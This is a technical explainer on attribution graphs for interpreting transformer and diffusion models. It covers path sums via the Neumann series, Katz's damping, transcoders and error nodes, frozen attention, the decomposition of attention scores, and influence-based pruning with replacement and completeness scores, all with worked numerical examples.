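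They also warned against confusing a total effect with a correlation. Two variables can be correlated because they share a cause, even if neither affects the other, and the estimated effects are only right if the model accounts for such causes. This problem comes from estimating the weights from data, whereas the weights of an attribution graph are computed from the network's parameters and its activations on the prompt.

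Fox (1980), in *Effect Analysis in Structural Equation Models*, presented efficient matrix methods for separating effects in this way and extended them to nonrecursive models, in which variables can affect each other in a loop.

### Graphs with cycles

Influence can go around a loop any number of times. A walk is a sequence of edges that may visit the same node more than once. In an acyclic graph, no walk returns to a node, so walks and paths are the same. In a graph with cycles, the theorem about matrix powers still holds, but A^k sums over all walks of k steps, including those that repeat nodes. The powers may then never reach zero, and the sum may be infinite.

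The series converges exactly when the spectral radius of A is below 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue, a number λ for which Ax = λx for some nonzero vector x. The matrix of an acyclic graph is nilpotent, so all its eigenvalues are zero and the series always converges. The spectral radius is never larger than the norm in *SCAN*'s proposition, so a norm below 1 is enough even for graphs with cycles. SAS's *Total, Direct, and Indirect Effects*, a page in the manual of a statistics package, gives the same rule for structural equation models, requiring all eigenvalues to have absolute values below 1 only when the model has cycles.

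Consider two nodes with an edge in each direction, both of weight 0.5. Walks from node 1 to node 2 have one step, three steps, five steps and so on, and their strengths add up to

0.5 + 0.125 + 0.03125 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.25) = 2/3.

The walks from node 1 back to itself add up to 0.25 / (1 − 0.25) = 1/3. The eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5, so the Neumann series converges and the inverse gives the same totals. The walks from node 1 to node 2 add up to 2/3, of which 0.5 comes from the only walk that repeats no node.

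If both weights are 2, the strengths from node 1 to node 2 are 2, 8, 32 and so on, and the series diverges. But I − A still has an inverse, and the entry of (I − A)⁻¹ − I from node 1 to node 2 is −2/3. This cannot be a sum over walks, since every walk has a positive strength. It is instead the value of x₂ in the solution of x₁ = 2x₂ + 1 and x₂ = 2x₁, where x₁ = −1/3. But if x₁ and x₂ start at zero and are updated in turn using these equations, they grow without limit.

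A computer would return −2/3 without an error message, so anyone who uses the inverse on a graph with cycles has to check the spectral radius first. The computation fails obviously only when the matrix is singular and so has no inverse, as in the two-node graph when both weights are 1.

Changing the units of the nodes helps explain why cycles matter for convergence. If a node is measured in units ten times larger, the weights of its incoming edges become ten times smaller and those of its outgoing edges ten times larger. In an acyclic graph, giving each node a sufficiently larger unit than the nodes before it makes every weight as small as desired without changing what the system does, so large weights alone cannot make the series diverge. In a cycle, changing a node's unit divides the weight of one edge and multiplies the weight of the next by the same factor, so the product of the weights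 around the cycle stays the same.

Attribution graphs have no cycles, but simplifying them can create some. In the five-node example, merging feature A and the logit T would produce an edge from the merged node to B and another from B back to the merged node.

### Katz's damping factor

A standard way to make the series converge is to reduce the weight of every edge by the same factor. Katz (1953) did this in *A New Status Index Derived from Sociometric Analysis* to measure people's standing in a group. Each member picks others in answer to a question such as "Who knows what is going on?" Counting how often each person is chosen ignores who chose them, so Katz also counted chains of two choices, three choices and so on. This way, being chosen by someone of high status counts for more.

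He assumed that each link works with the same probability a, independently of the others, so a chain of k links has weight a^k. Katz put the people who choose in the rows. With the people they choose in the rows instead, the sum is

aA + a²A² + a³A³ + … = (I − aA)⁻¹ − I,

where A contains a 1 for each choice and zeros elsewhere. A person's score is the sum of their row. The series converges if 1/a is larger than the largest eigenvalue of A. Katz recommended values of 1/a between that eigenvalue and about twice as much.

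His example has six people and a = ½.

| Person | Chosen by | Direct choices | Sum over all walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | D, F | 2 | 13 |
| B | C | 1 | 1 |
| C | B | 1 | 1 |
| D | C, E, F | 3 | 11.4 |
| E | D | 1 | 6.2 |
| F | A, B, C, E | 4 | 12.6 |

A moves from third place to first because the two people who chose A are the two most often chosen. B, C and E were each chosen once, but E scores far higher because D chose it.

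B and C form the two-node graph with weights of 0.5, since each chose the other and nobody else chose either. B's score of 1 consists of 2/3 from walks that start at C and 1/3 from walks that start at B and return. The index therefore gives people some credit for their own choices, which a sum over paths without repeated nodes would leave out.

The example also shows that the norm condition can be too strict for graphs with cycles. The largest row sum of aA is 2 and the largest column sum is 1.5, so neither of these norms is below 1. But Katz reports that the largest eigenvalue of A is less than 1.7, so the spectral radius of aA is below 0.85 and the series converges.

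A larger damping factor a gives long walks more weight, so the choice of a affects the result as well as whether the series converges. Katz thought the right value would depend on the group and the question, and assumed it was known "either by investigation or omniscience". In an acyclic graph, the series is finite even without damping, so a factor below 1 only discounts longer paths. With a = ½, the total from E to T in the five-node example would be 13/4 − 3/8 = 2.875 instead of 10, and would no longer be the part of T that comes from E.

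### Stopping the series early

Adding up the powers only as far as A^k counts the paths of at most k steps. *SCAN*'s algorithm computes such a sum by starting with A₁ = A and repeating

A_k = A·A_(k−1) + A

for a chosen number of steps N. The second matrix is A² + A, the third is A³ + A² + A, and so on. In an acyclic graph, the result is exact once N reaches the length of the longest path, and further steps leave it unchanged.

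If N is smaller, the total can be too high or too low. From E to T in the five-node example, the total is 0 after one step, 13 after two and 10 after three. Stopping at two steps overestimates the total because the three-step path is negative. If all weights are non-negative, longer paths cannot lower the total, so stopping early never overestimates it.

*One Nonlinearity Left* treats the cutoff as a choice about how deep a mechanism to include, since no numerical problem forces the series to stop. A path can have fewer steps than the number of layers it spans, because an edge can skip layers. For example, E→B→T goes from layer 0 to layer 3 in two steps. The post quotes measurements from the original work on attribution graphs, in which the mean path length was 3.7 with transcoders that each write to a single layer and 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later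 layers. The same cutoff can therefore leave out different amounts of influence in two graphs of the same model.

In a graph with cycles, no finite number of steps includes every walk. With weights of 0.5, the total from node 1 to node 2 is 0.5 after one step, 0.625 after three and about 0.656 after five, and it approaches 2/3. With weights of 2, the total after the same numbers of steps is 2, 10 and 42, and it keeps growing.

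The infinite sum can be the wrong quantity even when it converges. *Finite Feedback Cycling in Structural Equation Models* (2009) points out that the usual estimates assume effects go around a loop forever, although real processes may go around only a few times. In a simple hypothetical model, this assumption substantially biased many estimated coefficients. If influence between the two nodes with weights of 0.5 stopped after the first step, the true effect of node 1 on node 2 would be 0.5, a quarter less than the infinite sum.

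## What has to be linear, and how it is made so

A sum over paths describes a network only if every step on every path is linear. A transformer has nonlinear steps in its MLPs, attention patterns and normalization. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues rewrite the model as a local replacement model, which gives the same output on that prompt but connects its features through linear steps alone. The only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold that determines whether a feature is active.

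### Why nonlinear steps break the sum

In a linear step, doubling the input doubles the output, and the output for two inputs added together is the sum of their separate outputs. Multiplying weights along a path relies on the first property, and adding up paths relies on the second.

A unit that squares its input lacks the first property, and no single edge weight can correctly give both its total output and the effect of changing its input. At an input of 3, its output is 9 and its slope is 6. Using the slope as the edge weight would attribute 3 × 6 = 18 to the input, twice the actual output. A weight of 3 gives the correct total of 9, but it implies that lowering the input to 2 would lower the output by 3, when the output would fall by 5.

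For the second property, take a unit whose output is the amount by which its input exceeds 5, or zero if the input is smaller. If two paths deliver 4 each, the output is 3. Either path alone would produce nothing, so their separate effects add up to 0. If we instead measure each path's effect by how much the output drops when we remove that path, each effect is 3, and they add up to 6.

A step can add a constant, because this doesn't change its response to each input. The paths then add up to the total minus the constants' contribution.

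### Replacing the MLPs

An MLP layer contains many nonlinear units, often thousands. Before transcoders, researchers mostly found features with sparse autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct the activations at a single point in the model. To connect a feature before an MLP with one after it, they still had to go through the MLP's own units. Dunefsky and colleagues describe the usual measure, which multiplies the earlier feature's activation by the gradient of the later feature:

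z · ∂z′/∂z.

For the squaring unit, this gives the misleading 18. The gradient also depends on the input, so an edge measured on one prompt may not hold on another. For example, an experiment on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a certain later feature, but not whether it always does so or whether English surnames have the same effect.

A transcoder moves the nonlinearity from the edges into the nodes. Each of its features reads from the residual stream linearly, applies one threshold, and writes back linearly, so the step from one feature's activation to the next feature's input contains no MLP units. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) notes that transcoders and attention outputs together form a strictly linear graph for a given input, without approximating any nonlinear function. Transcoder features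 do not seem harder to understand than autoencoder features. In a blind comparison of 50 of each, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features.

However, a transcoder only approximates its MLP. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on an 18-layer research model. When the transcoder replaced every MLP, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. Small errors in early layers also grow as they pass through later layers.

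The local replacement model therefore includes a correction. For each token position and layer, Ameisen and colleagues compute the difference between the MLP's real output on the prompt and the transcoder's output, then add it to the transcoder's output as a constant. All activations and logits then match the original model's exactly. These constants are the error nodes of the attribution graph.

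The correction hides whatever the transcoder failed to learn, because an error node has no incoming edges and tracing stops there. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware with scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the features related to refusal came from. The graph also treats errors as fixed, although in the original model they would change if an earlier feature changed.

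An exact match on one prompt also does not show that the two models work in the same way. Even a transcoder with no error on its training data could respond differently from the MLP to unfamiliar inputs. Ameisen and colleagues call agreement in how the models compute "mechanistic faithfulness", and they test it separately by changing activations in both models.

### Fixing attention patterns and normalization

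An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can attend to. The dot product of a query and a key is the attention score for that pair of positions. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, which set how much the head attends to each position. This is nonlinear in two ways. The scores multiply one part of the stream by another, and softmax lowers the weights of the other positions when one position's score rises.

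If the attention weights stay fixed at their values on the prompt, the rest of the attention head's computation is linear. The head takes a weighted average of the residual stream over positions and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix, the OV matrix, which combines the value and output projections.

A graph with fixed attention patterns shows what information moved between positions, but not why. For example, Ameisen and colleagues studied how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". "National" has little influence in the graph, but they suspect it matters mainly by changing where the model attends, which the graph cannot show.

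Normalization divides the stream by a measure of its size before each attention block and MLP. Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and the measure is its length, 5. The result is (0.6, 0.8). If the first component of the stream doubles, the length becomes about 7.2 and the result is (0.83, 0.55). The second component of the result has fallen even though the second component of the stream is still 4. If the denominator is held at 5, the result is (1.2, 0.8), and each component of the stream affects only the matching component of the result.

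This simplification could hide a real mechanism. In many models, the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues cite a conjecture that this growth lets later layers obscure old information by writing new information at a larger scale. If a feature weakened earlier information only by increasing the denominator, the graph would not show that effect.

### The weight of an edge

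With these parts fixed, we can compute the linear weight between any two features. Let a be the activation of the source s, and let e be the encoder vector of the target t. A cross-layer feature has a separate decoder vector d_ℓ for each layer ℓ that it writes to. In target-by-source order, the direct attribution is

A(t, s) = a · Σ over layers ℓ of eᵀ J_ℓ d_ℓ,

where the sum covers the layers from the source's own up to the last one before the target's. J_ℓ is the frozen Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in the stream at the target per unit of change in the stream where the source writes. "Frozen" means that MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators stay constant. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, use ordinary transcoders, which write to one layer each, so their formula has a single term.

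The frozen Jacobian is a sum over routes. At each layer, a signal can stay in the residual stream, which leaves it unchanged, or pass through a head, which multiplies it by an attention weight and the head's OV matrix. Each route contributes the product of its steps.

For example, suppose the stream is a single number at each of two positions, followed by two attention layers. Each layer has one head, which multiplies what it reads by 0.5. Position 1 attends only to itself. Position 2 attends to position 1 with weight 0.4 in the first layer and 0.8 in the second, and gives the rest of its attention to itself.

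| Route from position 1 to position 2 | First layer | Second layer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head to position 2, then residual stream | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Head to position 2, then head from position 2 to itself | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Residual stream, then head to position 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Head from position 1 to itself, then head to position 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Sum | | | 0.82 |

If the source has activation 3 and decoder weight 1, and the target has encoder weight 2, the direct attribution is 3 × 1 × 0.82 × 2 = 4.92.

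A backward pass computes the sum, 0.82, without listing the routes. It starts with a sensitivity of 1 at position 2 after the second layer. Before that layer, the sensitivity to position 1 is 0.4 and to position 2 is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. Before the first layer, the sensitivity to position 1 is 0.4 × 1.5 + 1.1 × 0.2 = 0.82, and to position 2 it is 1.1 × 1.3 = 1.43. In a real model, the same pass starts from the target's encoder vector and gives the sensitivity to the stream at every earlier layer and position. The dot products of these sensitivities with the decoder vectors of all the active features then give every edge into that target, so each target needs one backward pass.

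The pass must not continue through the MLPs. If it did, the edge from s to t would include the effect s has on t through an intermediate feature m. Adding the path s→m→t would then count this effect twice.

An attribution graph sums over paths at two levels. Each edge combines all the routes between two features through attention heads and the residual stream, and the matrix methods then add up the paths made of these edges. If the edges s→m and m→t each combine four routes, the path s→m→t combines 16 routes.

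Dunefsky and colleagues instead treat attribution through each head as a separate step. They carry the target's encoder vector back through the head's OV matrix, take its dot product with the stream, and multiply the result by the attention weight. This identifies the heads on each path, but it produces far more paths.

### What the incoming edges add up to

In such a graph, each feature's incoming edges add up exactly to its input on the prompt, apart from constants. *DifFRACT*, which builds these graphs for diffusion models, specifies the constants.

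The main model in *DifFRACT*, FLUX.1[schnell], generates an image in four steps. It keeps separate residual streams for the text and the image, which exchange information through shared attention layers, so edges can run between text features and image features in either direction. *DifFRACT* makes the same three changes as in a language model. Normalization in this model also subtracts the mean, but that operation is already linear, so the mean does not have to be held constant. Each MLP's output passes through a gate that depends on the denoising step and a summary of the prompt, so the gate is constant within one graph.

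*DifFRACT* gathers everything that does not depend on the sources into an effective bias, b. It includes the target's encoder bias, the decoder biases of earlier transcoders, the constant parts of attention and normalization, and small corrections for rounding. If h is the target's total input, including the bias, the conservation identity is

h − b = Σ over all sources s of A(t, s).

In the five-node example, which has no biases, the edges into B are 5 and −2, which add up to B's input of 3. With a bias of 0.5, B's input would be 3.5, but the edges would still add up to 3.

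The identity is exact before any edges are dropped. *DifFRACT* discards attributions smaller than 0.001 and then measures how far the sum of the rest is from the correct total. Across 86 graphs, the median gap was 6.5% for image features and 4.2% for text features, and the largest gaps were almost 30%. Repeating four graphs at higher numerical precision changed the gap by at most 0.35 percentage points, so rounding explains little of it.

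The median gap was larger in two other image models, about 20% in FLUX.1[dev] and 43% in SD3.5-medium. This was mostly because the features' inputs were smaller, so a similar missing amount was a larger fraction of the total.

The identity would hold even for a very poor transcoder, because the error nodes make up for any mistake. How much a graph explains therefore depends on the share of the total that comes from features. After pruning, features supplied 84% of the input to text features on average, and error nodes only 3.5%. For image features, the shares were 46% and 30%.

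*DifFRACT* also traces features in only the first 16 of the model's 57 blocks, and each graph explains one feature at one position and one denoising step. The graph does not show how the later blocks turn that feature into part of an image.

### When features switch on or off

The second claim is that the graph predicts what will happen if a feature changes. This is a much stronger claim than the first because each feature still has a threshold. Ameisen and colleagues use the JumpReLU activation function, which outputs a feature's input if it is above the threshold and zero otherwise. The edges explain only the input to this function, while later features receive its output.

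As long as the same features stay active, the two differ by at most a constant and the local replacement model responds linearly. The five-node example shows what happens when the active features change. Suppose A and B have thresholds of zero and we weaken the embedding E.

| Strength of E | Activation of A | Input to B | T in the network | T from the path sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
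| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Halving E halves T, exactly as the path sum predicts. Removing E makes B's input negative, so B switches off. The path sum assigns B an activation of −0.5, which subtracts 1 from T, but the real B contributes nothing. The prediction fails once E falls below one seventh of its original strength, where B's input reaches zero.

With a threshold of 1, B would switch off earlier, when E falls to three sevenths. Its activation would then drop suddenly from 1 to 0 and lower T by 2, a jump that no linear prediction can include.

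Inactive features can also become active. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and facts suppress features for being unable to answer a question. If the familiar features became weaker, the suppressed ones could become active and change the answer. A standard graph omits the suppressed features because it shows only active ones.

Ameisen and colleagues found inactive features that matter by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and the invented "Michael Batkin". They can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect it matters. *DifFRACT* notes that the input to an inactive feature still breaks down exactly, but choosing which of tens of millions of inactive features to examine is much harder. As one approach, Ameisen and colleagues propose looking for features that would become active after removing just one other feature.

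Yang and colleagues also freeze the activation functions. This makes the model fully linear around the prompt, but it fixes the set of active features. Their transcoders keep only the 48 strongest features at each position, so in the real transcoder a feature can switch off because others have become stronger, even if its own input stays the same.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate further away. Changing a feature in the original model also changes attention patterns, normalization denominators and transcoder errors, so the local replacement model's predictions can be wrong even if no feature switches on or off.

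If an experiment holds attention fixed, changing a feature will almost automatically have the predicted effect on its direct targets, because the edge and the experiment use the same linear weights. Ameisen and colleagues therefore look for evidence in the effects further along a path.

### Where fixed attention leaves out the explanation

Fixing attention patterns reduces the graph's usefulness most when the task is mainly to choose where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues report that this makes the graph essentially useless for many prompts.

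In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong direct edges from features on the earlier word "Sally" to the output "Sally". These edges are correct, but they show only that the model copied the word, not how it found the right word to copy. Researchers had already explained how small models do this. Attention heads called induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it.

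The second example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answers B. In the graph, the answer comes mainly from features on the tokens that follow the letter B in the question. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Further investigation found three features that are active on correct answers, and changing them showed that they were crucial.

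A sum over paths cannot solve this problem. In both cases it would correctly add up the effects that pass through the fixed attention weights, but it would omit the computation of those weights, which determined the model's choice.

### Explaining the attention scores

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the problem by breaking down the attention scores themselves. A score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the query position's stream if the key position's stream is fixed, and the other way around. Suppose the stream at the query position is a sum of feature vectors u_i with activations a_i, and the stream at the key position is a sum of vectors v_j with activations b_j. If W is the matrix that combines the head's query and key projections, the score is

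Σ over i and j of a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W v_j),

plus similar terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each term measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. With a hundred active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for every head and every pair of positions.

These terms cannot simply become edges in the graph, because an edge has one source and each term depends on two features. Removing either feature removes the whole term. The terms explain the score before softmax, and raising the scores of all positions by the same amount would leave the attention pattern unchanged, so a high score matters only relative to the others. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every position, but they have no automatic way to find the important reasons for not attending somewhere.

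They also needed to know which heads carried each edge. This is difficult in a transcoder graph, because the number of routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. A backward pass gives the total contribution of these routes, but not the contribution of each one.

Kamath and colleagues avoided this by placing features in the residual stream at every layer and connecting only adjacent layers. No path within an edge can then pass through more than one head. Several heads in the same layer may still contribute to one edge, but each head's share is simple to calculate. They went back to sparse autoencoders to get these features, so their edges across MLPs are gradient approximations again. Two alternatives that put features on the attention layers accumulated more reconstruction error, and error nodes dominated the results.

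Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that most of its attention weights became zero. The resulting model needed 3.4 times fewer heads on average than the original, and 16.1 times fewer pairs of key and query positions, to account for 90% of the attribution along edges.

### The two examples revisited

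Kamath and colleagues found two steps in the "Aunt Sally" example. At the first "Sally", some heads match features for first names with features for titles that come before names, and copy the information that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they attend back to "Sally".

To test this, they removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the key side of the relevant heads and left it in place everywhere else. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This required changing between 3% and 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that other heads normally compensate when one stops attending, and a graph with fixed attention cannot include that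 response.

In the multiple-choice question, the heads that carried the answer attended to positions with features for a correct answer, and did so more strongly when the context called for choosing an option. Kamath and colleagues confirmed the role of these features by suppressing them on option B and adding them to A or C. But they could not explain how the model worked out that 1945 was correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other words.

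An edge that adds up all the heads can hide which heads carry the influence, as a third case shows. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both cases, important edges start from similar features on the word "banana", so the source features alone do not explain why the answers differ. The difference lies in the heads that carry these edges. One group attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it does not.

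### Later work on attention

Some researchers have tried to make attention itself easier to interpret. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the query-key space into a few interpretable components. Attention scores are high when a query and a key align in one of them. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces attention layers with many sparse units called Lorsa heads. Combined with transcoders, these heads reproduced the induction mechanism in a two-layer model, which was too small to show much else. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, users can now generate graphs that contain both Lorsa and transcoder units for Qwen3-1.7B.

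An explanation of what a head does on one prompt may not hold on others. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) re-examined a head that selects multiple-choice answers, this time on ordinary text. None of the examples where it was most active were multiple-choice questions. The head seemed to attend more generally to content that the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat, though the researchers were not fully convinced this was a single behaviour.

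Luger and colleagues found a clearer limit in a head that links the two parts of a year. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. On individual examples, the main interaction was between features for these two tokens, which suggested that the head would treat all years from 1000 to 1999 alike. When they tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

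## The influence score used to prune attribution graphs

A raw attribution graph is too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They score every node by the total strength of its paths to the output, delete the nodes that contribute least, and then do the same with the edges. The scores come from a Neumann series, but the matrix holds each input's share of its target's total input instead of the signed linear weights. Every score is therefore also a probability, and this property gives several measures of how well a graph explains an output.

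### From attributions to influence

The first step replaces every direct attribution with its absolute value. An input that inhibits a feature then counts as much as one that excites it by the same amount, so opposing paths no longer cancel.

The second step divides each absolute value by the total for its target. If D(t, s) is the direct attribution from source s to target t, the normalised matrix is

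A(t, s) = |D(t, s)| / Σ over all nodes m of |D(t, m)|.

Each row now sums to 1, except for the rows of embeddings and error nodes, which have no incoming edges and stay at zero. In the five-node example, the attributions into feature B are 5 from E and −2 from feature A. Their absolute values add up to 7, so E's share is 5/7 and feature A's is 2/7.

| Target | From E | From R | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
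| A | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.714 | 0 | 0.286 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 |

Multiplying raw attributions along a path counts activations twice, as the first section showed. Shares avoid this because each one is only the fraction of a target's input that comes from one source, so it has no units.

The third step sums over all paths:

B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Matrices A and B are unrelated to features A and B in the example. Entry (t, s) of matrix B is the influence of s on t. Feature B has an influence of 0.600 on the logit T through its direct edge. Feature A has an influence of 0.400 directly and 0.286 × 0.600 through feature B, or 0.571 in total. The embedding E has an influence of 0.750 × 0.571 + 0.714 × 0.600 = 0.857 through both features. The error node R has an influence of 0.250 × 0.571 = 0.143 through feature A.

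A real graph usually has several logits, because the model assigns some probability to many next tokens. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe an open-source library that includes the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if fewer are enough to cover 95% of the probability. The fourth step combines these logits into one score per node. If w(t) is the probability of logit t, the score of node s is

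influence(s) = Σ over all logits t of w(t) · B(t, s).

Suppose the graph contains two logits with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, and a feature has an influence of 0.5 on the first and 0.2 on the second. Its score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36. Dividing by the total probability of 0.9 turns this into a weighted average of 0.4 and leaves the ranking of the nodes unchanged.

Ameisen and colleagues correctly describe this step in their text as a weighted average of the logit rows of B, but their pseudocode multiplies B by the weights on the wrong side. With targets in the rows, that product measures how much the logits influence each node, which is always zero because logits have no outgoing edges. Transposing B first corrects the pseudocode.

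### A random walk back from the output

Since the shares in each row sum to 1, we can read them as the probabilities of a random walk. The walk starts at an output logit chosen in proportion to its probability. From each node t, it moves to an input s with probability A(t, s). It stops when it reaches a node without inputs.

The strength of a path is then the probability that the walk follows it from end to end. Entry (t, s) of A^k, the total strength of all k-step paths from s to t, is therefore the probability that a walk starting at t is at s after exactly k steps. In an acyclic graph, the walk can visit s only once, so being there after two steps and being there after three steps exclude each other, and their probabilities add. The sum over all k is therefore the probability that the walk ever visits s:

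B(t, s) = the probability that a walk starting at t visits s.

A node's influence therefore cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 only if every path from the output back to an embedding or error node passes through it.

It also follows that the influences of the embeddings and error nodes add up to exactly 1, because every walk ends at one of them. In the example, 0.857 + 0.143 = 1. (If the logit weights sum to 0.95 and nobody rescales them, the total is 0.95.)

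The influences of all nodes, including features, add up to more than 1, because a walk usually visits several. Each step takes the walk to one new node, so the sum equals the average number of steps, or the mean path length. In the example, the sum is

0.600 + 0.571 + 0.857 + 0.143 = 2.171.

We can check this directly. The walk takes three steps if it goes from T to feature B and then to feature A, which happens with probability 0.600 × 0.286 = 0.171. Otherwise it takes two steps, so the average is 2.171 steps.

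Attribution rollout can be interpreted similarly because its rows also sum to 1. In rollout, every walk takes one step per layer and ends at an input token.

### Pruning nodes and edges

To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence and keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for about 80% of the total. In the example, the total is 2.171, so the threshold is 1.737.

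| Node | Influence | Share of the sum | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.857 | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| B | 0.600 | 27.6% | 67.1% |
| A | 0.571 | 26.3% | 93.4% |
| R | 0.143 | 6.6% | 100% |

The next step scores the edges between the remaining nodes. Deleting nodes also deletes their edges, so the algorithm first scales each node's remaining inputs to sum to 1 again and recomputes the influences. The score of an edge is its normalised weight times the influence of its target:

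score(s→t) = A(t, s) · influence(t).

A logit has no influence on itself in B, so the algorithm uses the logit's probability instead. The table shows the edge scores for the example before any nodes are pruned.

| Edge | Normalised weight | Influence of target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B→T | 0.600 | 1 | 0.600 |
| E→A | 0.750 | 0.571 | 0.429 |
| E→B | 0.714 | 0.600 | 0.429 |
| A→T | 0.400 | 1 | 0.400 |
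| A→B | 0.286 | 0.600 | 0.171 |
| R→A | 0.250 | 0.571 | 0.143 |

An edge's score is the probability that the random walk crosses it. The scores therefore add up to the mean path length, just as the nodes' influences do. Ameisen and colleagues keep the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98% of the total. Here they would keep all six edges, since even the weakest has 6.6% of the total. In a real graph with millions of edges, most are weak enough to fall in the last 2%.

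### Which nodes are exempt

The printed pseudocode exempts no type of node from pruning. Followed literally, it would remove even the logits, because their influence of zero ranks them last. A working version must exempt at least the logits.

*DifFRACT* never prunes error nodes, because deleting them would hide how much of a feature's input the transcoders failed to explain. It ranks input embeddings together with features, and in practice the embeddings always scored high enough to be kept.

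These choices can change the result, and so can whether the node that crosses the 80% mark is kept. The pseudocode drops that node, while *DifFRACT* keeps it.

| Rule applied to the example | Nodes kept besides T |
|---|---|
| Stop before the running total passes 80% | E, B |
| Stop once the running total reaches 80% | E, B, A |
| The same, with error nodes exempt | E, B, A, R |

In a large graph, the first two rules differ by a single node. Exempting error nodes matters more because it changes the total that the 80% refers to. Embeddings and error nodes have a combined influence of 1, which is 1/2.171, or 46%, of the sum in the example and would be 25% with a mean path length of 4.

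### Replacement and completeness

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes.

The replacement score is the share of end-to-end influence that runs from the embeddings to the output entirely through features. Since error nodes have no inputs, no path from an embedding can pass through one. The replacement score is therefore the total influence of the embeddings, which is also the probability that the random walk ends at an embedding. It is 0.857 in the example.

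The completeness score looks at one step at a time. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines it as the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or embeddings instead of error nodes, averaged over nodes with their influence on the output as weights. In the example, feature B and the logit T receive nothing from errors, and feature A receives a quarter of its input from R. With weights of 0.600, 1 and 0.571, completeness is

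(0.600 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 0.571 × 0.75) / (0.600 + 1 + 0.571) = 0.934.

In terms of the walk, completeness is the fraction of all steps that do not lead to an error node. Each walk takes at most one such step, at its end, and the probability that it does so is one minus the replacement score. Dividing this by the average number of steps gives a simple relation:

completeness = 1 − (1 − replacement) / (mean path length).

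For the example, this is 1 − 0.143/2.171 = 0.934, as before. A graph with long paths can therefore have a high completeness score and a low replacement score. If one step in ten leads to an error node, only about 59% of walks take five steps without reaching one.

A third measure sorts the influence of the embeddings by path length. Summing the powers of A only up to A^ℓ gives the influence of paths with at most ℓ steps. For E, this is 0 with one step, 0.729 with two and 0.857 with three. Dividing by the replacement score gives the proportion of embedding influence that comes from paths of at most ℓ steps, which is 85% for two steps. The mean length of these paths is 2.15, slightly below 2.171 because it leaves out the walks that end at R, which are longer on average.

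### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues used these measures to compare cross-layer transcoders with per-layer transcoders, which each write to a single layer. Both had 10 million features in total. They averaged the scores over 260 prompts and published example graphs. The example path lengths come from a pair of graphs for an analogy about capital cities, and the two example scores come from a pair for the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone".

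| Measure | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The completeness scores are almost the same, so a single step is about equally likely to lead to an error node in either graph. The large difference in replacement scores comes mainly from the number of steps. By the relation above, a walk takes about 2.0 steps on average in the cross-layer "telephone" graph and 2.9 in the per-layer one.

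Across all prompts, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change. Adding features also helped a great deal, but with diminishing returns.

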